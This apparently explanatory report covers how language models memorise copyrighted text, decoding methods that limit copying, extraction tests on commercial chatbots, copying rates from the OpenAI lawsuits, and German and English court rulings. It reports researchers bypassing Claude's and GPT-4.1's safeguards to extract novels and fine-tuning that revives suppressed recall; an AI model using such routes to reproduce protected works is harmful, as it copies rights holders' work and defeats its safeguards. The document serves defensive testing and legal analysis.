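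Users will complain when the filter wrongly blocks an answer. Microsoft provides a feedback button for this, but a complaint is of little use unless the developer can find out what happened. Each time the filter acts, it should record the matching passage, the work it matched and the version of the index. A reviewer can then see whether the error came from a stock phrase, an expired copyright or a false copyright claim, and correct the index entry for everyone. In a case like Halas's, the developer should let the user prove control of the website, for example by placing a code on it, and then exempt its text for that account.

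## Decoding methods with a mathematical limit on copying

Some researchers have tried to limit how likely a model is to copy any work by changing how software picks each token. Their methods compare the model with one that was not trained on the work, and don't require a list of protected works.

### Near access-freeness

US copyright law allows two people to write the same thing by coincidence. To prove copying, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness. For each protected work, they define a "safe" model that trained without access to it. The real model may have trained on the work, but its output probabilities have to stay within k bits of the safe model's.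 For every prompt x and every possible output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x)

Suppose the safe model has a 10⁻³⁰ probability of writing a particular 50-token passage from a novel, or about 25% per token. If k is 20, the real model can be at most 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely to write it. That limits its probability to about 10⁻²⁴, so a trillion attempts would have at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the passage.

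The same budget does not protect a ten-token phrase. If the safe model gives each token a 25% probability, it would write the phrase about once in a million attempts, so the real model could write it every time without breaking the limit. With k = 100, the real model could also write the whole 50-token passage every time.

The limit also applies to the total probability of any set of outputs, such as all the texts a court would consider substantially similar to the novel. If a user pastes in a chapter and asks for a copy, the safe model will also reproduce it, so the condition allows the copying. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable because people don't hold a word processor responsible for text its user pastes in.

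Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness restricts only a model's outputs. A model could store its entire training set in its parameters and still meet the condition. Near access-freeness is therefore poorly suited to open-weight models, because users can run them without the safeguard.

A weaker version limits the average divergence over all outputs (the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence) instead of the largest, so it allows occasional copying. A model that behaved like the safe one 99% of the time and recited the 50-token passage the other 1% would have an average divergence of less than one bit, but would need a budget of about 93 bits under the strict version. The weaker version gives a similar guarantee only if the divergence is rarely far from its average.

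### CP-Fuse

Training a separate safe model for every book would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues suggest splitting the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. For any protected work, one of the two models has never seen it and can serve as the safe model. Their algorithm gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescales these values to add up to 1.

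A language model has too many possible answers for software to do this with complete texts. Applying the rule to one token at a time is practical, but it ignores how much the model has already copied. CP-Fuse, which Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, introduced, keeps track of this. It combines the two models' probabilities for each token as follows:

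log p(y_t) = α_t log p₁(y_t) + β_t log p₂(y_t) + γ_t

CP-Fuse sets new weights α and β at every token, and γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the text so far is much more likely under one model, that model may be reproducing training text, so CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other.

To test this, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. They trained each model for 50 passes over its own set of 3,000 examples, enough for it to memorise them. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs for one of the two sets.

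| | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that memorised the set | 1,470 | 1,398 | 1,316 |
| MemFree | 165 | 111 | 64 |
| Both models, fixed equal weights | 273 | 342 | 37 |
| CP-Fuse | 70 | 56 | 28 |
| Model that never saw the set | 43 | 42 | 26 |

CP-Fuse copied almost as little as the model that had never seen the text, and it could still write working code. It solved 47% of the problems in one programming benchmark, compared with 42% to 43% for the individual models it combines and 32% for MemFree, which sometimes broke a program by changing a variable name.

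The method fails when a work is in both training sets. Both models then predict the same next word, neither dominates, and CP-Fuse does not shift the weights, so it continues the passage. The experiment avoided this by using sets with no overlap. With web data, a developer would have to put every edition, reprint and quotation of a novel in the same half, which is at least as hard as deduplication. CP-Fuse is therefore likely to be weakest on famous books, which models memorise best. Abad and colleagues do not settle how well it works when the sets partly overlap.

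### Anchored Decoding

Anchored Decoding, from February 2026, does not need a split corpus. Its anchor is a small model trained only on the openly licensed Common Pile, either TinyComma 1.8B or Comma 7B. The anchor restrains a stronger "risky" model, such as Llama 3.1 70B, that may have memorised protected books. The user chooses a budget k per token, so an answer of up to T tokens has a total budget of K = kT. *Anchored Decoding* describes four steps:

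1. Both models read the prompt. The software finds the five tokens that the risky model predicted better than the anchor by the widest margins, averages those margins (as logarithms), and subtracts the result from the budget. The opening of a famous novel usually produces a large "prefix debt", so the anchor writes the first few words alone.
2. For the t-th token of the answer, the software calculates an allowance: max(0, kt − divergence spent so far − prefix debt).
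3. It chooses the probabilities closest to the risky model's that diverge from the anchor's by no more than the allowance. If the risky model is already close enough, the software uses its probabilities unchanged. If the allowance is zero, it uses the anchor's. Otherwise, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the two.
4. It picks a token and records the divergence actually spent. Any unused allowance carries over.

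Most tokens count little toward the limit because both models predict the same ordinary words. Reciting a novel counts heavily toward it because the risky model assigns nearly all the probability to words that are unlikely under the anchor model.

The method guarantees that the divergence over a whole answer does not exceed K for any prompt. The main version measures divergence as an average over the possible next tokens, so a single token can exceed the allowance. A strict version caps every token individually. In tests, it produced more fluent text but more factual errors at the same level of protection.

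Even the strict guarantee is loose at practical settings. The researchers use k = 1.5 and 200 tokens as a typical high-protection setting. This gives a total budget of 300 nats, which lets the model be up to e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, times more likely than the anchor to write a given text. If the anchor gives the words of a 200-token passage an average probability of 10% each, the model's probability of writing the passage is still limited to about 10⁻⁷⁰. But if the first 150 tokens of an answer use none of the budget, a 50-token passage at the end could use all of it. At the same average probability per word, the anchor gives that passage a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so the guarantee would not restrict it at all.

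The evidence that the method works therefore comes mainly from experiments in which models continued passages from 16 copyrighted novels and wrote biographies of real people. The next table compares methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma.

| Method | Biography claims supported by web sources | Fluency (1 to 5) | Time per token, relative to Llama alone |
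|---|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 9% | 3.0 | Not given |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| RCAD | 37% | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 | 1.1 |

RCAD lowers the probability of words that would become more likely if the model were shown a protected passage. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words, such as "the", from a smaller model. A system prompt asking Llama not to copy never reached the 75% mark. Anchored Decoding also had the best scores with the five other pairs of models tested.

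Some of the competing methods were at a disadvantage. CP-Fuse is designed for two equally capable models with separate training data, and MemFree used a blocklist built from only one retrieved passage per prompt. The word-based measures of copying covered only the first 100 words of each answer and could have missed a passage that used up saved budget near the end. The researchers found, however, that copying usually starts early, which is why they added the prefix debt.

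The main drawback is the loss of obscure facts, since the two models also diverge when the risky one has learned a fact that the anchor has not. Asked for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described an American man. With k = 0.5, the combined models described a woman born in Los Angeles, and with k = 1 they gave IU's correct nationality. A better anchor would reduce this problem, but openly licensed models are still much weaker than the best commercial ones.

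The two models must also split text into the same tokens. A byte-by-byte version avoids this requirement but takes about 1.5 times as long as Llama alone and needs 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds.

### Objections and replies

A truly safe model may not exist for widely copied works. Openly licensed text sometimes quotes protected books, so an anchor model trained on it may have memorized the quotations. *Anchored Decoding* acknowledges this problem but points out that its anchors' training data is public, leaves out the novels used in the test, and led to little copying. This is a fair answer for whole chapters but not for famous lines.

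Lawyers object that a limit on probability is not a test of infringement. Katherine Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that near access-freeness is based on a misunderstanding of the law, because someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Niva Elkin-Koren and others add that such limits restrict lawful uses, including copying facts, public-domain works and fair use, and are too lenient when many documents contain the same protected text.

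Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, accepts that the legal defence fails. If an output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the model had access to that work, however small k is. Cohen thinks the method can help only by making such outputs rare. Cohen also replies that nobody proposes replacing copyright law with a formula. A developer who wants a sufficient condition for avoiding infringement can accept one that is too strict, but not one that is too lenient.

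Cohen also proves that near access-freeness can fail to prevent copying, even when the user knows nothing about a work's wording. The proof uses the split-data algorithm with a deliberately bad training method that stores every work in a lookup table under a description of its ideas. Given the description of a particular children's book, one model returns the book with certainty, while the other, which was not trained on it, gives it a probability of, say, 10⁻³⁰. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every other text, so rescaling raises the book's probability from 10⁻³⁰ to 1. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, because the algorithm does not fix k in advance. For this prompt, k is about 100 bits, which is too high to stop the model from reproducing the book.

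A fixed k limits copying in each answer but not the total across repeated prompts. Cohen proves this by constructing a model that meets the condition for a fixed k but reveals up to k bits of its training data per answer. At 20 bits per answer, a program could collect a 90,000-word novel, stored as plain text, in about 216,000 answers. An ordinary model would not leak text this systematically.

In an experiment, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a variant of the algorithm. When prompted with a picture's original caption, the generator copied the picture in 0.40% of single attempts. When they made repeated attempts and kept the closest result, the rate rose to 13.64%. With specially optimised prompts, the rates were 8.52% for single attempts and 77.36% for repeated ones. Cohen points out that choosing the closest result requires already having the picture, so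 the rates for single attempts are more worrying. Because the experiment used a variant, it is strong but not conclusive evidence against the published algorithm.

Close paraphrase is harder to assess. In principle, the limit covers paraphrases and translations, because a model that never saw a novel is unlikely to produce its first chapter in Spanish. But given a plot summary, a safe model may write a similar scene, and the limit then permits the real model to do so more often. *Anchored Decoding* includes a small experiment in which models wrote stories from one-sentence plot summaries. The method reduced how often several of the original characters' names appeared and kept more fluency than the alternatives tested. But matching names are weak evidence of copied scenes, and the researchers leave a fuller study of paraphrase and translation to future work.

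### A clean-room definition

Cohen's proposed repair is a definition based on clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. The definition covers everything a user does with a model, including prompting it repeatedly and using outside knowledge. It compares the real model with a clean-room model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. If a user would copy with probability at most β using the clean-room model, they must copy with probability at most κ using the real one. Under mild assumptions, this requirement rules out the lookup-table model.

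Cohen proves that training with differential privacy meets the definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item draws on any copyrighted work. A novel and a parody of it would count as two. For a dataset that draws on N copyrighted works, the guarantee holds for:

κ ≥ (e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

Here ε and δ are the privacy settings, and each complete work counts as one training example. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 works with ε = 5 and a negligible δ. If a careful user has a one-in-a-billion chance of copying in the clean room, the real risk is at most about 0.15%. If that chance is one in a million, the formula gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could keep the clean-room chance somewhere around these two values, but concedes that nobody, including the user, can check it.

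Cohen thinks it is hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, but that one with tens of thousands of items would be feasible, though expensive. A dataset of that size could be enough for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on it would not remove anything the model memorised in pretraining. If some works break the rule, the guarantee still holds for the others.

Cohen also proposes that when copying does occur, the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. This rule is simpler than present indemnities, which can depend on how a customer configured a filter or used an output. Those details may be hard to reconstruct, whereas experts for both sides could search the training data for copies if the provider had kept it and a court gave them access.

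## Testing deployed products for copied text

A commercial chatbot combines a model with chat training, a system prompt and filters. Users get the combination, so a company has to test the whole product, even if each part does well in a separate test. Researchers who tried to extract entire books from such products recovered nearly all of one novel. Experts in a lawsuit searched millions of real chats and found about one copied passage per million chats.

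### Extracting books from four products

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four products between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, and chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They supplied only the opening words of each book, so the rest had to come from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

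Users of these products cannot see the model's token probabilities, so the researchers could not calculate how likely a passage was. They compared the whole output with the book instead, using a score called near-verbatim recall:

1. Software finds runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order.
2. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any shorter than 20 words.
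3. It joins the remaining runs if no more than ten words separate them, then discards any shorter than 100 words.
4. It adds up the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divides by the length of the book.

If a model copies 60 words, changes one and copies 50 more, the score counts 110 words, but an isolated run of 90 copied words is not counted. The score also misses passages the model reproduces in the wrong order, so it tends to understate copying. It had to be conservative because the companies do not disclose their training data, and only a long match is convincing evidence that the model learned the text from a copy.

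The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Product | Near-verbatim recall | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Complied after the researchers bypassed its safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | Complied directly |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | Complied directly |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Complied after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, then refused at the end of the first chapter |

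Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two of them in copyright. Most other experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had picked books whose text was likely to be recoverable. They mainly report the best single run for each book, with different settings for each product, and warn against using the results to rank the companies.

Extracting a book's text was sometimes cheaper than buying the book. *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the *Harry Potter* extraction cost $2.44 with Gemini and $8.16 with Grok, while Claude cost between $55 and $135 per book. The longest continuous passage extracted was 9,070 words.

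Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By then, the procedure still worked on some of the products. The companies have since replaced all four models, and the results do not show how the successors would perform. Newer and larger Llama models usually memorised more than older ones, but the companies have had more than a year to improve their safeguards.

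### Recall revived by fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune their commercial models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested whether this could undo the training that stops a model from reciting books. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, a task a maker of writing software might reasonably choose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. None of these books was in the fine-tuning data.

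Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's matches covered an average of 7.4% of each book, and none was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models' matches covered 85–90% of some books by other writers, the figure that Cooper disputed. The average for books by authors outside the fine-tuning data was 48.5%.

These percentages look similar to those for *Harry Potter* but mean much less, because more than three-quarters of the average came from runs of five to nine words. Runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of it, which works out at roughly 3% of a typical book:

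0.485 × 0.056 ≈ 0.027

For a few books, the longer runs alone are strong evidence. They covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* with GPT-4o, and 41.6% of *Sapiens* with Gemini.

The researchers varied the fine-tuning data to find out what revived the recall:

- **Other novelists.** Five randomly chosen pairings of one author's books for fine-tuning and another's for testing gave results similar to Murakami's.
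- **Public-domain novels.** Virginia Woolf's novels revived about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as Murakami's did.
- **Synthetic stories.** Machine-written stories produced almost no long matches, although the task was the same.

The likely explanation is that Woolf's and Murakami's books were already in the models' pretraining data, and fine-tuning on this familiar text made the models reproduce other text from pretraining. An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B supports this. The model reproduced a lot of text before chat training and very little afterwards. Fine-tuning on Murakami brought most of it back, so chat training had evidently suppressed the reproduction without removing the books from the model.

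The researchers also searched for the recovered passages in two web corpora totaling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 90% of the matches longer than 150 words were in neither corpus, but 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen. This suggests that the models trained on complete books, though the evidence is circumstantial because an exact search can miss slightly altered copies. If they did, removing pirated collections before pretraining would have prevented much of the verbatim reproduction.

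A company that sells fine-tuning cannot prevent this by checking customers' files for copyrighted text, because Woolf's novels are in the public domain. It needs an output filter that stays on after fine-tuning. Google's filters lowered some of Gemini's scores in this study, but the model still reproduced long passages.

Most business customers fine-tune on material unlike novels, such as support messages or contracts. The study did not test such material, but the model has probably never seen it before, so fine-tuning on it may revive very little memorized text, as with the synthetic stories.

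### Copying in ordinary chats

Evidence about how often chatbots copy text verbatim in ordinary use comes from the lawsuits that the *New York Times* and other news publishers brought against OpenAI. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in a filing of 23 October 2026 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million.

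OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (September 2026) describes the count but gives no minimum length for a "verbatim" match. The publishers' experts also searched chats and found rates between 0.02 and 1.1 per million. The longest verbatim passages the memorandum mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

In a memorandum of the same title for a related case brought by authors, OpenAI reports a search of the same 20 million chats for text from 212 books. Its expert found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages, or 0.7 per million chats. Twelve were no longer than 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122 words. (The memorandum adds that none was more than 0.017% of a book, which for 122 words would require a book of over 700,000 words.)

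According to OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025 they selected almost 20 million chats from a list of metadata, which included details such as each chat's date but not its text. OpenAI then retrieved the chats and removed personal information.

With 24 cases, chance alone would leave the rate somewhere between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. Flaws in the sample could matter more. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court in July to bar OpenAI from relying on it. They make four main complaints:

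- OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the chats they had chosen, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error.
- The final sample contains too few chats in which ChatGPT retrieved web pages to answer a question.
- Redactions hide names and web addresses that their experts needed for searches. An early version of the sample had 19 billion redactions.
- OpenAI had already deleted billions of other chats, including some that it should have kept for the case.

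These are the publishers' allegations, and the court had not yet ruled on them when both sides filed motions in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

The replaced chats could not easily change the overall picture. Suppose the originals contained copied text ten times as often as the rest of the sample. The rate would then be:

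0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 12 ≈ 2.3 per million

Copying would still be rare. The other complaints are harder to assess, because nobody can estimate how many matches the redactions hide or what the deleted chats contained. The publishers' experts found similarly low rates, but their results do not settle the matter because they worked with logs that OpenAI supplied.

Because the test ran without web retrieval, the count includes only text the model reproduced from memory. When ChatGPT opens an article and repeats part of it, the words come from the page, so deduplication and the goldfish loss would not prevent the copying. A reader sees the same copied text either way, so a product test should include copying from both sources and report the two separately.

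OpenAI has also handed over older chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce 88 million chats from before it had a filter against regurgitation. Added to the sample, these make 108 million. PPC Land reports that experts in the news cases alleged 68 instances of regurgitation in a set of that size, or about 0.6 per million. The older chats apparently did not raise this rate, as they should have if the filter were the main reason copying was rare. However, the experts used different methods, and people's use of ChatGPT changed over the period.

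### Rare events on a large scale

A rate per million chats depends heavily on which chats and works a company includes. Most people ask ChatGPT about topics unrelated to these publishers. Before anyone had searched the sample, the publishers estimated that 10 to 60 chats per million would involve their content. On that estimate, 20 million chats would include 200 to 1,200 relevant ones, and the 24 instances would be 2% to 12% of those. The estimate may be badly wrong, but it shows how the overall rate can be tiny even if the rate is much higher among the users who matter most to a newspaper.

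The count also covers only the works in the lawsuit and the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it leaves out other publishers, songwriters and business customers. The publishers say OpenAI has archived tens of billions of consumer chats. At 1.2 instances per million chats, every 10 billion chats would contain about 12,000 instances of copying from these publishers alone.

### Why the figures do not conflict

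The rate in ordinary use is an average over everything that people type:

rate = Σ (share of chats with prompt x) × (probability of copying after prompt x)

Extraction tests look for prompts that are likely to make a product copy text. Users may almost never send those prompts, so the prompts barely affect the average rate of copying across all chats. A product can therefore reproduce most of a novel for a determined researcher and still copy text in only one chat in a million.

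GPT-4o has produced both results. It is one of the models at issue in the authors' case, where OpenAI's expert found so little copying. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that, when given plot summaries, GPT-4o produced no match longer than 26 words before fine-tuning, but reproduced more than two-thirds of *Coraline* in long passages afterward.

Experts on both sides of the lawsuits also tried to make OpenAI's models copy text. The table gives their results as OpenAI reported them.

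| Test | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | More than 68,000 answers | No copying |
| OpenAI's attempts to force copying of 19 articles | More than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the text on average |
| Publishers' attempts to force copying | More than 250 million prompts | Partial copying of less than 2.6% of works, and under 4.4% of each on average |
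| Authors' attempts to force copying | More than 5.3 million prompts | A longest passage of 1,899 words, from *A Game of Thrones* |

Small percentages can still describe a lot of text, although OpenAI emphasises how little these efforts produced. The *Times* alone is suing over about 6 million articles, and 2% of those would be 120,000. The first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because finding no copying in 68,000 answers rules out only rates above about 44 per million, which is far higher than the rate in the chats.

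The studies also defined copying differently and tested different products. The near-verbatim recall measure ignores matches shorter than 100 words, so a 43-word match from a news article would have scored zero. A low rate of copying in ChatGPT is no evidence about Gemini or Grok, which reproduced text from *Harry Potter* without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

The rate of copying in ordinary use better indicates how often readers receive copied text by accident. Extraction results matter more when one success is enough, for example if someone wants to publish the recovered book.

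### A test plan

A company should run separate tests for ordinary use, determined extraction and fine-tuned versions, and repeat them as the product changes.

| Test | What to run | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | A random sample of real chats, plus a second sample of chats that mention protected works or their authors | Matches per million chats, and the rate among relevant chats |
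| Determined extraction | Repeated attempts on famous, random and newly published works, with a fixed budget | Near-verbatim recall for each work, the longest passage, and the number and cost of attempts |
| Fine-tuned versions | The same works, after fine-tuning on public-domain novels, synthetic stories and typical business documents | The change from the original model, with the output filter on and off |
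| Retesting | All three tests on a fixed set of works and a new set | Changes since the last test, with the exact product version and date |

To measure copying in ordinary use, the company should sample chats before routine deletion removes any. If it finds no matches in n chats, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore need about 3 million chats without a match to show that copying occurs in fewer than one chat per million. The company should count matches of at least 20, 50 and 100 words separately, since a single unexplained definition of "verbatim" makes results hard to compare.

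Reading millions of private conversations would be a serious intrusion, so the company can have software search them inside its own systems and save only the matching passages and a little context. The search should run before any redaction, because a redaction in the middle of a copied paragraph can split it into pieces too short to count as matches. Business customers' contracts may forbid such searches, in which case the company would need their permission or would have to simulate typical use.

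Extraction tests should cover both the app and the programming interface, with chat training, system prompts and filters in place, because the two may have different safeguards. The tested works should include a matched set published after the model was trained, for comparison. The company should decide what counts as failure before testing, and report results for each work as well as an average. For a product with safeguards, a reasonable limit is no continuous passage of more than 100 words from any protected work within the testing budget.

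Outside testers should do part of this work. OpenAI explains in its memorandum in the authors' case that it fills its output filter with text that its own tests found the models were likely to regurgitate, so the filter cannot be expected to catch passages those tests missed. The company should add whatever the outside testers find to the filter, but keep a separate set of test works that it never uses to improve the safeguards. Otherwise, later tests will mostly confirm that the filter blocks passages already on its list.

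A company that sells fine-tuning cannot run the full set of tests on every customer's model. It can test a few representative models in depth and run a short automatic check on each new one, prompting it with the openings and plot summaries of works that the original model is known to have memorised. A model that produces long matches should stay offline until the company has checked that its filter catches them.

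The company should repeat the full tests before it releases a new model and at least every few months after that. It should also run a shorter test after each change to a system prompt, filter or web search tool, because these changes can alter the results even when the model stays the same. The company also needs a way for outside researchers to report successful extractions, and should rerun the researchers' procedure after each fix.

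## How courts treat memorised text and the safeguards against reproducing it

A rights holder can object to copying works to train a model, keeping a copy in the model's parameters, and giving a user an answer that copies a work. Courts can rule differently on each of these acts. An output filter can prevent copied answers, but it cannot undo copying that took place before or during training.

| Case | Copying for training | Copy in the model | Copying in outputs |
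|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, 2025), song lyrics | Not at issue | Yes | OpenAI liable |
| *GEMA v. Suno* (Germany, 2026), music | Unlawful | Yes | Suno liable |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK, 2025), photographs | Claim dropped | No | Copyright claim dropped |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, 2025), books | Fair use, except for pirated sources | Assumed, not decided | None alleged |
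| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, 2025), books | Fair use on the evidence presented | Not decided | No long passages shown |
| *New York Times* litigation (US), news | Awaiting a ruling | Not decided | Awaiting a ruling |

None of these rulings comes from an appeal court.

### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" with web search switched off, and received altered but recognisable versions. In some tests, they used custom chatbots they had set up as experts able to reproduce any lyrics in full. Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025.

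In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the judges of LG München I inferred memorisation by comparing the model's outputs with the original lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, and the judges, citing Cooper and Grimmelmann, thought them too long and complex to reappear by chance. OpenAI argued that a user can get a model to produce almost anything. To show this, it wrote a riddle of 13 questions, including six times six and the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, whose one-word answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, whose own prompts had been simpler.

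German law treats any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive the work from it, even if they need a device. LG München I held that lyrics spread across a model's parameters meet this test. The judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to a type of JPEG that scatters an image's information through the file. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. The judges added that a copy still counts if retrieving it takes special knowledge or full access to the parameters.

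OpenAI also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that it covers copies made while preparing a training corpus, because these only serve the analysis that follows. They found that it does not cover lyrics that stay in the finished model, whether or not OpenAI meant to keep them, because those lyrics serve no further analysis. They added that, if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current techniques, the exception does not cover training on protected works. That standard would be hard to meet, since even the Apertus models, trained with the goldfish loss, reproduced some very widely copied texts. On this reasoning, a developer would need a licence for a famous song or good evidence that its model had not memorised it.

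The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple, though a user who provokes an output may become responsible instead. It prohibited OpenAI from storing the lyrics in its models or reproducing them in answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges refused OpenAI's request for six months to adjust, partly because the company had known about the complaint for a year and could have trained a new model in that time. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) described it as under appeal in August 2026.

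### Suno and the 176 prompts

The same chamber ruled on 31 July 2026 against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. This time GEMA sued over the music of six works, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted the model with each song's original lyrics, title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the others.

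According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Suno argued that its model's parameters had too little room to store even 1% of the training data, and asked why the model would have kept these six songs in particular. Limited capacity is a good argument against a model storing everything, but a weak one against its storing six hits. Repetition in the training data is a likely reason it would have kept these songs, since models memorise some works far better than others and popular songs circulate in many copies.

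Suno had a better argument about the prompts, which contained full lyrics. Lyrics fix the number of syllables and much of the rhythm, so some of the similarity might come from the words GEMA supplied. Cooper made a similar objection to the plot summaries in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. GEMA also chose the most striking output for each song but said that others infringed too, so the 176 prompts do not give a success rate of one in 176. Running the same procedure on songs released after the model's training would show how much of a melody the model can guess from lyrics alone.

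According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026), the judges found the prompts open-ended and compared the music themselves, refusing Suno's requests for expert evidence. They concluded that the model had memorised the songs and that Suno was making copies in Germany by keeping the model on German servers. GEMA lost its claim under the right of "making available" because that right requires that users can get a work when they choose, and someone who may need 176 attempts cannot do that. GEMA won instead on a broader right of communication to the public.

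Suno had trained its model in the United States, so the judges applied US law to the training and rejected fair use. They prohibited Suno from copying the six works for training, even in the United States. Bristows explains that the court took jurisdiction under a special German rule for collecting societies, which publishers and record labels cannot use. Suno had also taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloads, so it lacked the lawful access that the mining exception requires. The judges said not all models memorise their training data and that their ruling on fair use was specific to this case. The judgment was not final, and the deadline for an appeal had not passed by 7 September, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

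### The English ruling and the EU's highest court

In November 2025, a week before the Munich lyrics ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model's parameters did not store any of Getty's photographs.

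The Suno ruling conflicts with this one, but more narrowly than The Freelance suggests in calling it a direct contradiction. Getty argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing the works, because making it involved copying them. It did not try to prove that the model had memorised particular photographs, whereas GEMA showed the court recognisable lyrics and melodies. An English claimant with evidence like GEMA's might do better than Getty. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, but according to PPC Land, no appeal court in either country had ruled on it as of early August 2026.

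The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question for Germany and the other member states, but not for the UK. In *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian publisher complains about both the training and the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court has asked how EU copyright law applies. The case was still pending in August 2026, and Bristows expected the Advocate General to give the court a non-binding opinion in September. The Munich judges decided not to wait and refused Suno's request to refer questions to the EU court, because they considered the existing case law sufficient.

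### Whether a model is a copy

US courts have not decided whether a model contains copies of what it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper (2026) note in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that judges have rejected the broader claim that every model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. If a model does contain copies, a court that finds them infringing could order the model destroyed, and anyone who publishes its parameters would be distributing the copied works.

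The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a text fits this definition. Like a compressed file, the model's parameters look nothing like the text, but they are stored on a physical disk, training has fixed the text in them, and a computer can extract it.

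Developers describe the same facts differently. OpenAI told the Munich court that its models' parameters reflect relationships among all the words in the training data, and that there is no separate record of any one song to find or delete. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some copyright experts also hold that a model stores information in small pieces and assembles it only in response to a prompt. On this view, no copy exists until the model answers, so the law should deal with the answer.

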